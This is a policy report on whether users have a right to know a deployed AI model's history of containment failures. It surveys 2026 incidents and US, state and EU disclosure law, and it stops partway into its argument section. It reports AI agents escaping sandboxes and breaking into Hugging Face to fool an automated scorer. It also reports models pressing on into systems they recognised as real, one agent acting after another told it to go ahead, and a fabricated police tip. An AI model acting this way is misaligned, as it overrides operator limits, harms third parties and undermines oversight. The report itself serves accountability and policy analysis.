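# Whether users have a right to know a deployed AI model's history of containment failures

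## What containment failures are, and how those of 2026 came to light

A containment failure occurs when an AI model acts outside the environment, permissions or oversight its operator set, without anyone instructing it to. In 2026 several of the largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledged such failures. In many cases, a model being tested reached the computer systems of companies or governments that had no part in the test. Some of the models were prototypes that customers will never use, and others had the same names as products on sale.

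These disclosures started a dispute about who should be told about such events. Regulators, investors and the organisations whose systems a model has entered have some legal claim to the information, but the people and firms that use the model have almost none. One position is that developers owe users the whole record, because users decide whether to rely on the model. Another is that reports should go to regulators and affected organisations, who can act on them. A third is that users should get a limited, independently checked record. Much of the disagreement depends on facts, so this report begins with the events and the terms used to describe them.

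### Versions, safeguards, agents and sandboxes

A model such as Claude or GPT is a very large set of numbers that a developer produces through training. Developers save many such sets, including intermediate ones called checkpoints, and name the ones they mean to keep. Each named set, such as Claude Opus 4.7, is a model version. Versions that share a base model or training form a lineage, which usually includes internal and restricted versions as well as those sold to the public.

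Developers serve a model version to customers with safeguards: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, separate programs called classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring of what the model does. The deployed model is the version together with these safeguards and the tools the developer provides with it. Developers often remove some safeguards during testing to learn what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI (2026) likewise reduced its models' tendency to refuse cyber requests for its July tests. The same version can therefore run with few safeguards in a laboratory while running with many in a customer's office, so an incident report that gives only a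 product name does not fully identify the system.

An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run programs, browse websites or fill in forms over many steps with little supervision. A developer can run hundreds of agents from a single version of a model at once. A sandbox is a computing environment, cut off from outside systems, in which the developer trains or tests a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out the actions a model attempts and limit whether those actions can affect anything outside. For some tasks OpenAI also disables internet access. This isolation depends on software and on people configuring it properly. It can fail because a model gets through a barrier or because someone left one open, and both happened in 2026.

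### The October guidance, and why a jailbreak is something else

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such events: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks; and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies use the term "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would say AI. The term does not indicate how capable a system is. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use it in official communications.

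The agencies' central term is the "SI control incident", which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out in detail. An event qualifies if one or more agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the controls, security measures or policies (explicit or implicit) that the operator used to define the task or maintain human oversight. A "control near-miss" falls short of an incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition of a control incident is close to that of a containment failure, except that it requires the actions to be "significant". A trivial form sent to the wrong website can therefore be a containment failure without clearly being a control incident.

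Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that an event counts as a control incident whether or not it affects anyone beyond the developer. He also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from the older notion of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers.

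An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page that an agent reads (a prompt injection), or plants a hidden trigger in the model beforehand, the agencies treat what follows as instructed. The same reasoning excludes jailbreaks, in which a person words requests to get a model past its safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an administration official, reported that the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 after another company claimed to have jailbroken one of them, Mythos. That claim, true or not, was about what a determined person could make the model do. A containment failure happens while the model is doing an ordinary task for its operator and nobody is trying to misdirect it. A firm that trusts its staff might therefore care little about jailbreaks but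 a great deal about containment failures.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises this distinction and calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. An organisation whose systems an agent has damaged must make the same repairs whether or not an outsider instructed the agent. This is a fair objection for incident response but a weaker one for disclosure, because users need to know the cause of a failure to judge whether it could recur in their own work.

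The line is also hard to apply. In OpenAI's July case, one agent wrote in its reasoning that an action would be unauthorised, and held back until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. No human instructed either agent. The agencies' phrase "one or more SI agents" suggests treating the group as a single source, which seems sensible, but the definition does not settle what to do when the second agent belongs to a different company. Anthropic's cases are difficult because the company had instructed its models to break into a target, and they broke into the wrong one.

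### The cases

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing several models on very hard cybersecurity problems. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board they used, 70,000 messages, and some 700 agents taking part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

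Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but that it did not know which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had touched OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents on 20 July. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

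An internal research model drove most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part. OpenAI had never intended to release the internal model, and has since deactivated it and cut off its own researchers' access to it. According to OpenAI's August account, Sol agents repeated part of the intrusion and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Forlini described Sol as "now-released" on 26 August, and in July OpenAI had mentioned Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that customers may already have had Sol at the time.

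OpenAI's first account also needed correcting on the models' motive. In July it reported that the models had gone to Hugging Face to find the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded in August that the models had already found a way to produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI commissioned that review and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, but gave the reviewers around 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning.

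OpenAI's post prompted Anthropic to review the records of 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. In each case, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic classes the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because no model broke through any barrier.

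The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and it carried on. Anthropic's post does not state whether customers could already buy this version.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran, one of them belonging to a security company. Its reasoning considered that the internet might be real and then talked the possibility away. Mythos 5 went on sale in June 2026, and an export-control order led Anthropic to switch it off three days later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.
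- An internal research model, not on sale, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

SecurityWeek reports that this search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found in August in a further batch of transcripts while gathering material for METR. It involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic later sold in finished form. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it exceeded its permissions without breaking through a technical barrier.

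*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, after a delay of nearly two months. TechRadar's commentary dates the breach to May and Google's confirmation to roughly four months later. The two figures would be consistent if the shorter one counts from Google's discovery of the breach and the longer one from the breach itself, but this is a guess. Neither account names the Gemini version, so customers cannot tell whether it was on sale. TechRadar's commentary also lists Meta as a fourth developer with incidents to disclose, but gives no date, model or description of what happened.

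In a second serious case, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Neither Fischer and Presta nor the TechRadar commentary identifies the model.

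The last group of cases is milder. Anthropic had by then widened its search to tests in which models were supposed to have internet access. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it first looked for cases as severe as the summer's, found none, and moved on to less serious ones. In one case, a model was meant to complete a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications in total and processed none of them. PJ Media, a partisan outlet, cites a State Department official as saying that 19 were submitted in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Hoefer gives only the months, in an order that suggests both were in the same year.

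In the other case, on 18 July, a model testing randomly chosen websites found a page for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted an invented sighting. A spam filter caught it before any detective read it. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not expressly forbid submitting forms. The words "explicit or implicit" in the federal definition matter here because most people would take a rule against false murder tips for granted. News accounts of both cases refer only to "Claude" or a test model and don't give a version.

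| Case | Occurred | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Public told | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026, after unauthorised activity from May | 19 July; traced to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 21 July; Hugging Face had already found the intrusion | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
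| Anthropic: fourth organisation | January 2026 | August | – | September | SecurityWeek |
| Google: three companies | May 2026 | – | – | About September | TechRadar, Fischer and Presta |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 84 days before notice | About a month before notice | Day 84; no calendar date | September 2026 | TechRadar, Fischer and Presta, Geo News |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May 2026 and August (year uncertain) | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October | PJ Media, Geo News |
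| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* |

A dash marks a date that the accounts listed do not supply.

The delays in the table have different causes. Anthropic did not notice the Philadelphia tip for 72 days, then took nine days to tell the police and two more to tell the public. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. In the Australian Medicare case, about 54 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, and OpenAI chose to wait the remaining month. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have helped in the Medicare case but made very little difference in Philadelphia.

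The date of discovery is hard to establish. OpenAI gives 19 July for the Hugging Face attack, but it also acknowledges in its August account that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

In all of these cases, the developer held most of the evidence. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it but could not tell whose model was responsible. No account describes a user of any of these models discovering an incident, and a user probably could not have, since the events took place in tests that users never see.

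### How complete the public accounts are

The broadest count comes from Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October, Manifold's ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. In each, an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. The median time from the first such action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosures fully explained the root cause in only 24% of the incidents and gave the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold also found that disclosures omitted or only partly gave 92% of the core details of the agents' setup, such as system prompts and reasoning settings.

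These figures come from a vendor with an interest in the problem looking large, and they depend a good deal on how it counted. The ledger ranges from sandbox escapes to attacks on software supply chains, so it is not a list of containment failures at the big laboratories. It includes only incidents that somebody made public, and those still secret would lengthen the median if they ever came out. The measured delay also depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July came ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, but 70 days after the first unauthorised message between its agents on 12 May. (The 70 days match Manifold's median by coincidence.) The Mitiga executive's tally is also imprecise. He finds roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four laboratories between July and October, thinks the true number is probably over 80, and reckons that about half reached an outside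 party.

The 12% figure bears most directly on users, and it does not depend on when timing begins. It amounts to about seven of the 59 incidents. In the other fifty or so, a customer who read the disclosure carefully would still not know whether it concerned the model they were using.

### Four audiences for a disclosure

"Disclosure" can mean telling any of four audiences, and developers have often told one but not another. Anthropic informed the government agencies whose websites its models had misused, but did not name them in its public post. The public learned of the State Department's involvement from the department itself.

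Regulators and other government bodies can compare reports from several companies, demand more detail, and keep that detail confidential. The next section covers what the law obliges developers to tell them. Affected third parties are those who did not choose to use the model but whose systems or interests it reached, such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police. They need to know quickly what the model touched so they can repair it.

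The public includes journalists, researchers and rival developers. Publicity has already done some practical good, since OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic to begin the search that uncovered its own break-ins. The October guidance asks for sharing with all three audiences. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the public part as sharing details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

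It makes no separate provision for users, the people and organisations that choose to use a model. These include consumers with a chat app, companies that buy access for their staff, and developers who build products on the model. Users can read a public post like anyone else, but the post need not cover what they would ask first, whether the event involved the version they use and what has changed since. The custom of informing users is stronger in ordinary software security. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that putting customers' safety first may mean contacting a product's users before announcing a flaw publicly.

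In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face told its users which assets showed no sign of tampering, advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, and gave an address for questions. In August, OpenAI assured its customers that the events had not affected their data or the working of its products. This addressed the security of their information, but not how a customer running GPT-5.6 Sol should interpret the model's part in the attack.

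## Who must be told under present law

*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement that AI developers tell the public about dangerous model behaviour before it causes concrete harm. The European Union has a reporting duty, but the reports go to officials. Users of a model therefore depend on rules written for regulators, investors, and people whose data has leaked, which sometimes make a little information public. Consumer law protects buyers more directly, although legislators wrote most of it with other products in mind.

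### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
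- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model acting in one of several ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

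Most of the containment failures of 2026 fall well short of this definition. No account of them reports a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near a billion dollars, so they could qualify only under the deception trigger. The Hugging Face attack might meet it, because OpenAI's agents got round their isolation and tried to fool the scorer during a test of hacking skill, not deception. But the state would still have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply evaded its barriers, and whether the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's break-ins fit the definition less well, because the models went out through a connection that people had left open. The visa forms and the false murder tip are clearly outside it. The federal guidance of October 2026 uses a much broader definition, but it is voluntary.

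The developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. The statute does not expressly require the developer to identify the model version, so even the state might not be able to tell a customer which product was involved.

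The customer could not get the report anyway, because the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's Public Records Act. It found that publication might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report containing only anonymised, aggregated information and no trade secrets. Users will be able to learn from it roughly how many incidents the office has reviewed. Since few companies train models of this size, a knowledgeable reader might sometimes guess which developer was involved, but probably not which model version.

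California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the report does not have to include incident history. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part.

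The most useful provision for users may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that falsely claimed its controls against such risks had never failed could violate this ban, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that never mentioned the subject would comply. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

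The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four triggers but sets a tighter deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw warning signs in May, well before the company traced the attack to its agents. If the report were late, New York could argue that the facts known in May were enough to establish that belief. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves a developer more room to argue that nobody had yet put the facts together.

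New York's confidentiality rules resemble California's. Its freedom-of-information law does not cover the reports, even after the responsible office shares them with another government body. The first anonymised annual report is due in 2028. However, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the new office may make rules that require more reporting or publication, including of information that follows a critical safety incident. New York could perhaps use this power to order some disclosure to users without a new statute. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no such rules exist yet.

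The third state is Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers will have 72 hours to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, also describes two stages. The emergency management agency's first anonymised report is due in 2029.

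The audits are the part of the Illinois law that offers users something new. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer complies with its published framework, which covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A user could therefore learn whether the auditor thought the developer's process for handling incidents worked, but not necessarily which incidents it had handled.

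### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act places its reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk". Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

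Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

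This definition is broader than California's. Harm to property must be serious but need not reach a billion dollars, and a leak of personal data might qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights. But the outcome must have happened, so the definition excludes near misses. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

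In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Commitment 9 of the code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm. An initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. Signatories also commit to reporting the chain of events, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. These details would cover most of what a business customer would want to know after an incident.

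Customers do not receive these reports either. Article 55 makes everything officials obtain under it, including trade secrets, subject to the Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78. Anyone may ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general access rules, but those rules contain exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, and the Commission would probably rely on both.

Firms that build products on another company's model have a stronger position. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that model providers owe information to these "downstream providers", who can complain to the Commission if they do not get it. Article 53 requires documentation that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of required contents does not mention past incidents, but a firm could argue that a known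 tendency to exceed permissions is a limitation it needs to understand. Consumers and ordinary business customers cannot make this argument, because Article 53 does not cover them.

| Law | In force | Report due | Who receives it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
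| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual report from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Redacted audits; anonymised annual report from 2029 |
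| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No regular publication of reports |

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in the EU?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's website, suggests that the EU AI Act may not have required a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

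One doubt is whether the harm was serious enough to require reporting. The attack did not kill anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, so it would have to count as serious harm to property or as an infringement of fundamental rights. The code of practice offers some support for reporting, since it sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. But the code is voluntary, and it can't widen the definition in the Act.

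The Act's exemption for research is the larger obstacle. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. It reports that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable to the summer's incidents, but it also cites, through Euronews, a Commission official who says the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. The exemption fits a test that stays in the laboratory, but it is much less clear that legislators meant it to cover one that accidentally reaches another company's live systems.

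The answer might also differ between the two kinds of model that took part. The exemption could cover the internal research model, which was never on sale. It is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol if customers already had that model in July, because the testing would then have taken place after release.

Nearly all the known cases of 2026 happened during tests. If the exemption covers tests in which a model escapes, the EU's reporting duty would not apply to most known containment failures, including those of models that developers later sold. Users would then rely on developers to report voluntarily, even to the regulator.

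The RubyGems case shows how much reporting already depends on the developer's judgement. In September 2026, independent security researchers alleged that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

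Euractiv's inference that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly seems reasonable, but the facts do not establish a breach of the Act. If the agents did only what OpenAI describes, it is hard to see which of the harms in Article 3(49) occurred. On the researchers' account, the agents may have attempted serious harm without causing it, and the definition does not cover attempts. Both incidents would still interest a user who wanted to know how often OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits.

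Informal contact has been quicker than formal reporting. Commission officials said at the end of July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days later, on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the office's first binding requests for information to 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models on the market, but the Commission did not name the recipients.

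*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report from October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged their voluntary documents insufficient. One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Bloomberg also says the Commission approached the two companies in October, so there may have been more than one round. Bloomberg adds that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

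Bloomberg has since reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. Its unnamed sources said officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument may help the Commission with the research exemption, because it concerns how a company manages risk rather than whether a particular attack was a "serious incident". The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

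### People whose data leaked, and investors

Merken and Scarcella report that all 50 US states require companies to notify individuals after security breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. No comprehensive federal law does the same, though separate federal statutes cover sectors such as healthcare and finance. These laws are the clearest existing examples of a legal right to be told about an incident directly, and they apply whether a criminal or an AI agent caused it.

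But the right to be told belongs to the people whose data leaked, whether or not they have ever used an AI model. If the live data that Claude Opus 4.7 reached included personal information covered by notification law, the people it described might be entitled to a notice, most likely from the company that held the data. A business that used Claude every day would get no notice and might never hear of the incident.

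Under US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, a public company must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of determining that it is material to them. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company. Filings are public, so users can read them too, much sooner than the annual summaries that the states will publish.

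Users are unlikely to learn much about containment failures from SEC cybersecurity disclosures. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident in terms of threats to the company's own systems and information. When a developer's agent breaks into another firm, that firm is the more obvious one to file, provided it is publicly traded and the damage is material. A break-in is also less likely to be material for the largest developers, since one that would alarm a customer might not affect the finances of a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. The rule does not cover developers with no publicly traded securities.

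### Whether consumer law covers a concealed history

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella note that this power could apply to a company suspected of misrepresenting the safety of its AI systems, either by concealing known dangers or by making inaccurate claims about safeguards. Inaccurate claims are the easier case. A developer has probably given customers a false impression if it advertises an agent that "stays within the permissions you set" while knowing that the same version has repeatedly exceeded its permissions.

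Complete silence is harder to challenge. Under the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. International Harvester, a tractor manufacturer, knew that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors' tanks and did not adequately warn the people who used them. Accidents were rare, and in 1984 the FTC decided that the company's silence had not deceived buyers. But it found the silence unfair, because the injuries were severe and an effective warning would have cost little.

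The tractor case is a useful precedent for users because it concerned a rare but serious hazard that the maker knew about and buyers did not. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Users cannot easily avoid a risk that nobody has told them about. Injury would be harder to prove, because burning fuel hurt the people who operated the tractors, whereas the known containment failures of 2026 mostly reached organisations that were not customers. The FTC would need evidence that the same behaviour was likely to harm users or other consumers.

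The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) treats it as misleading to omit material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. This applies even if the seller has made no false claim. The directive also covers decisions about whether to keep a product, so a developer might have to tell existing subscribers about an incident that occurred after they signed up.

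In theory, this is probably the best argument that a consumer in the EU already has a right to some of a model's history. It depends on showing that the average consumer would have chosen differently with that information, which seems plausible for an agent with access to someone's email and bank account but doubtful for a chatbot that drafts birthday messages. It would also be a stronger argument for disclosing significant incidents than for disclosing the entire record. The directive protects only consumers, so a hospital or a bank that buys access to a model would have to rely on its contract or on national law, even though it has more at stake than most consumers.

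Product liability law adds a duty to warn customers after a sale. Many US states recognise some version of it. The American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law (1998), an influential summary that courts may choose to follow, sets out when a reasonable seller would give such a warning:

- The seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
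- The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

AI developers meet the practical conditions unusually well. They have their customers' account details, can display a message inside the product, and can explain how to restrict an agent's permissions, whereas a car maker may struggle to trace the third owner of an old vehicle. It is far less certain that a failure in a test reveals a "substantial risk" to customers, particularly if the deployed model runs with safeguards that the developer removed for the test. Courts have not settled whether a model that customers reach over the internet is a product or a service. The duty matters mainly after someone has been hurt, because a customer who has suffered no harm generally cannot sue over a missing warning.

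In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a model released earlier will generally remain under the old rules unless its developer substantially modifies it. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its presentation, including warnings and instructions.

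The directive's rules on evidence could require a manufacturer to disclose a model's incident history. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which would often include records of the same model's earlier failures, with protection for trade secrets where necessary. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can rebut this. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain harms: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A person would normally see the history only after suffering one of these harms, too late to help them decide whether to use the model.

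### Where reports would go under federal proposals

Merken and Scarcella describe two proposals before Congress as of September 2026. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would cover many containment failures that the state laws miss, because the duty to report would not depend on deaths or enormous losses. The other proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce ask AI companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm, under a "duty of care" standard. The department would have to ask for this evidence to receive it. Neither proposal, as they describe it, would require companies to notify users.

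A federal rule could also change who receives reports under the state laws. California, the first state to require these reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Developers could then comply with the federal standard instead, and California might stop receiving some reports because that standard does not have to require sending them to the state. The New York State Senate included a similar option but required developers who use it to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois also accepts equivalent federal rules for incident reporting but, according to Morrison Foerster, only if the federal regime includes independent audits.

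States can designate guidance documents, so a state could in principle designate the voluntary federal practices of October 2026. It would first have to find them at least roughly as strict as its own rules and aimed at catastrophic risk, and either finding could be challenged. In California and New York, a developer that chose to follow the designated guidance would then break state law if it failed to meet it. The October practices include telling affected parties and, where appropriate, the public, neither of which the state laws require after an incident. Designation could make some of that sharing compulsory for developers that opted in, though users would still learn of incidents only as members of the public.

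## The case that users are owed the record

A "right to know" can mean several things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four elements of rights: privileges, claims, powers and immunities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person has a privilege to do something, such as pick up a shell on a beach, if they have no duty not to do it. Users already have a privilege to read about a model's incident history, since nobody forbids it. But a privilege puts no duty on anyone else, so it doesn't help users if the developer has published nothing.

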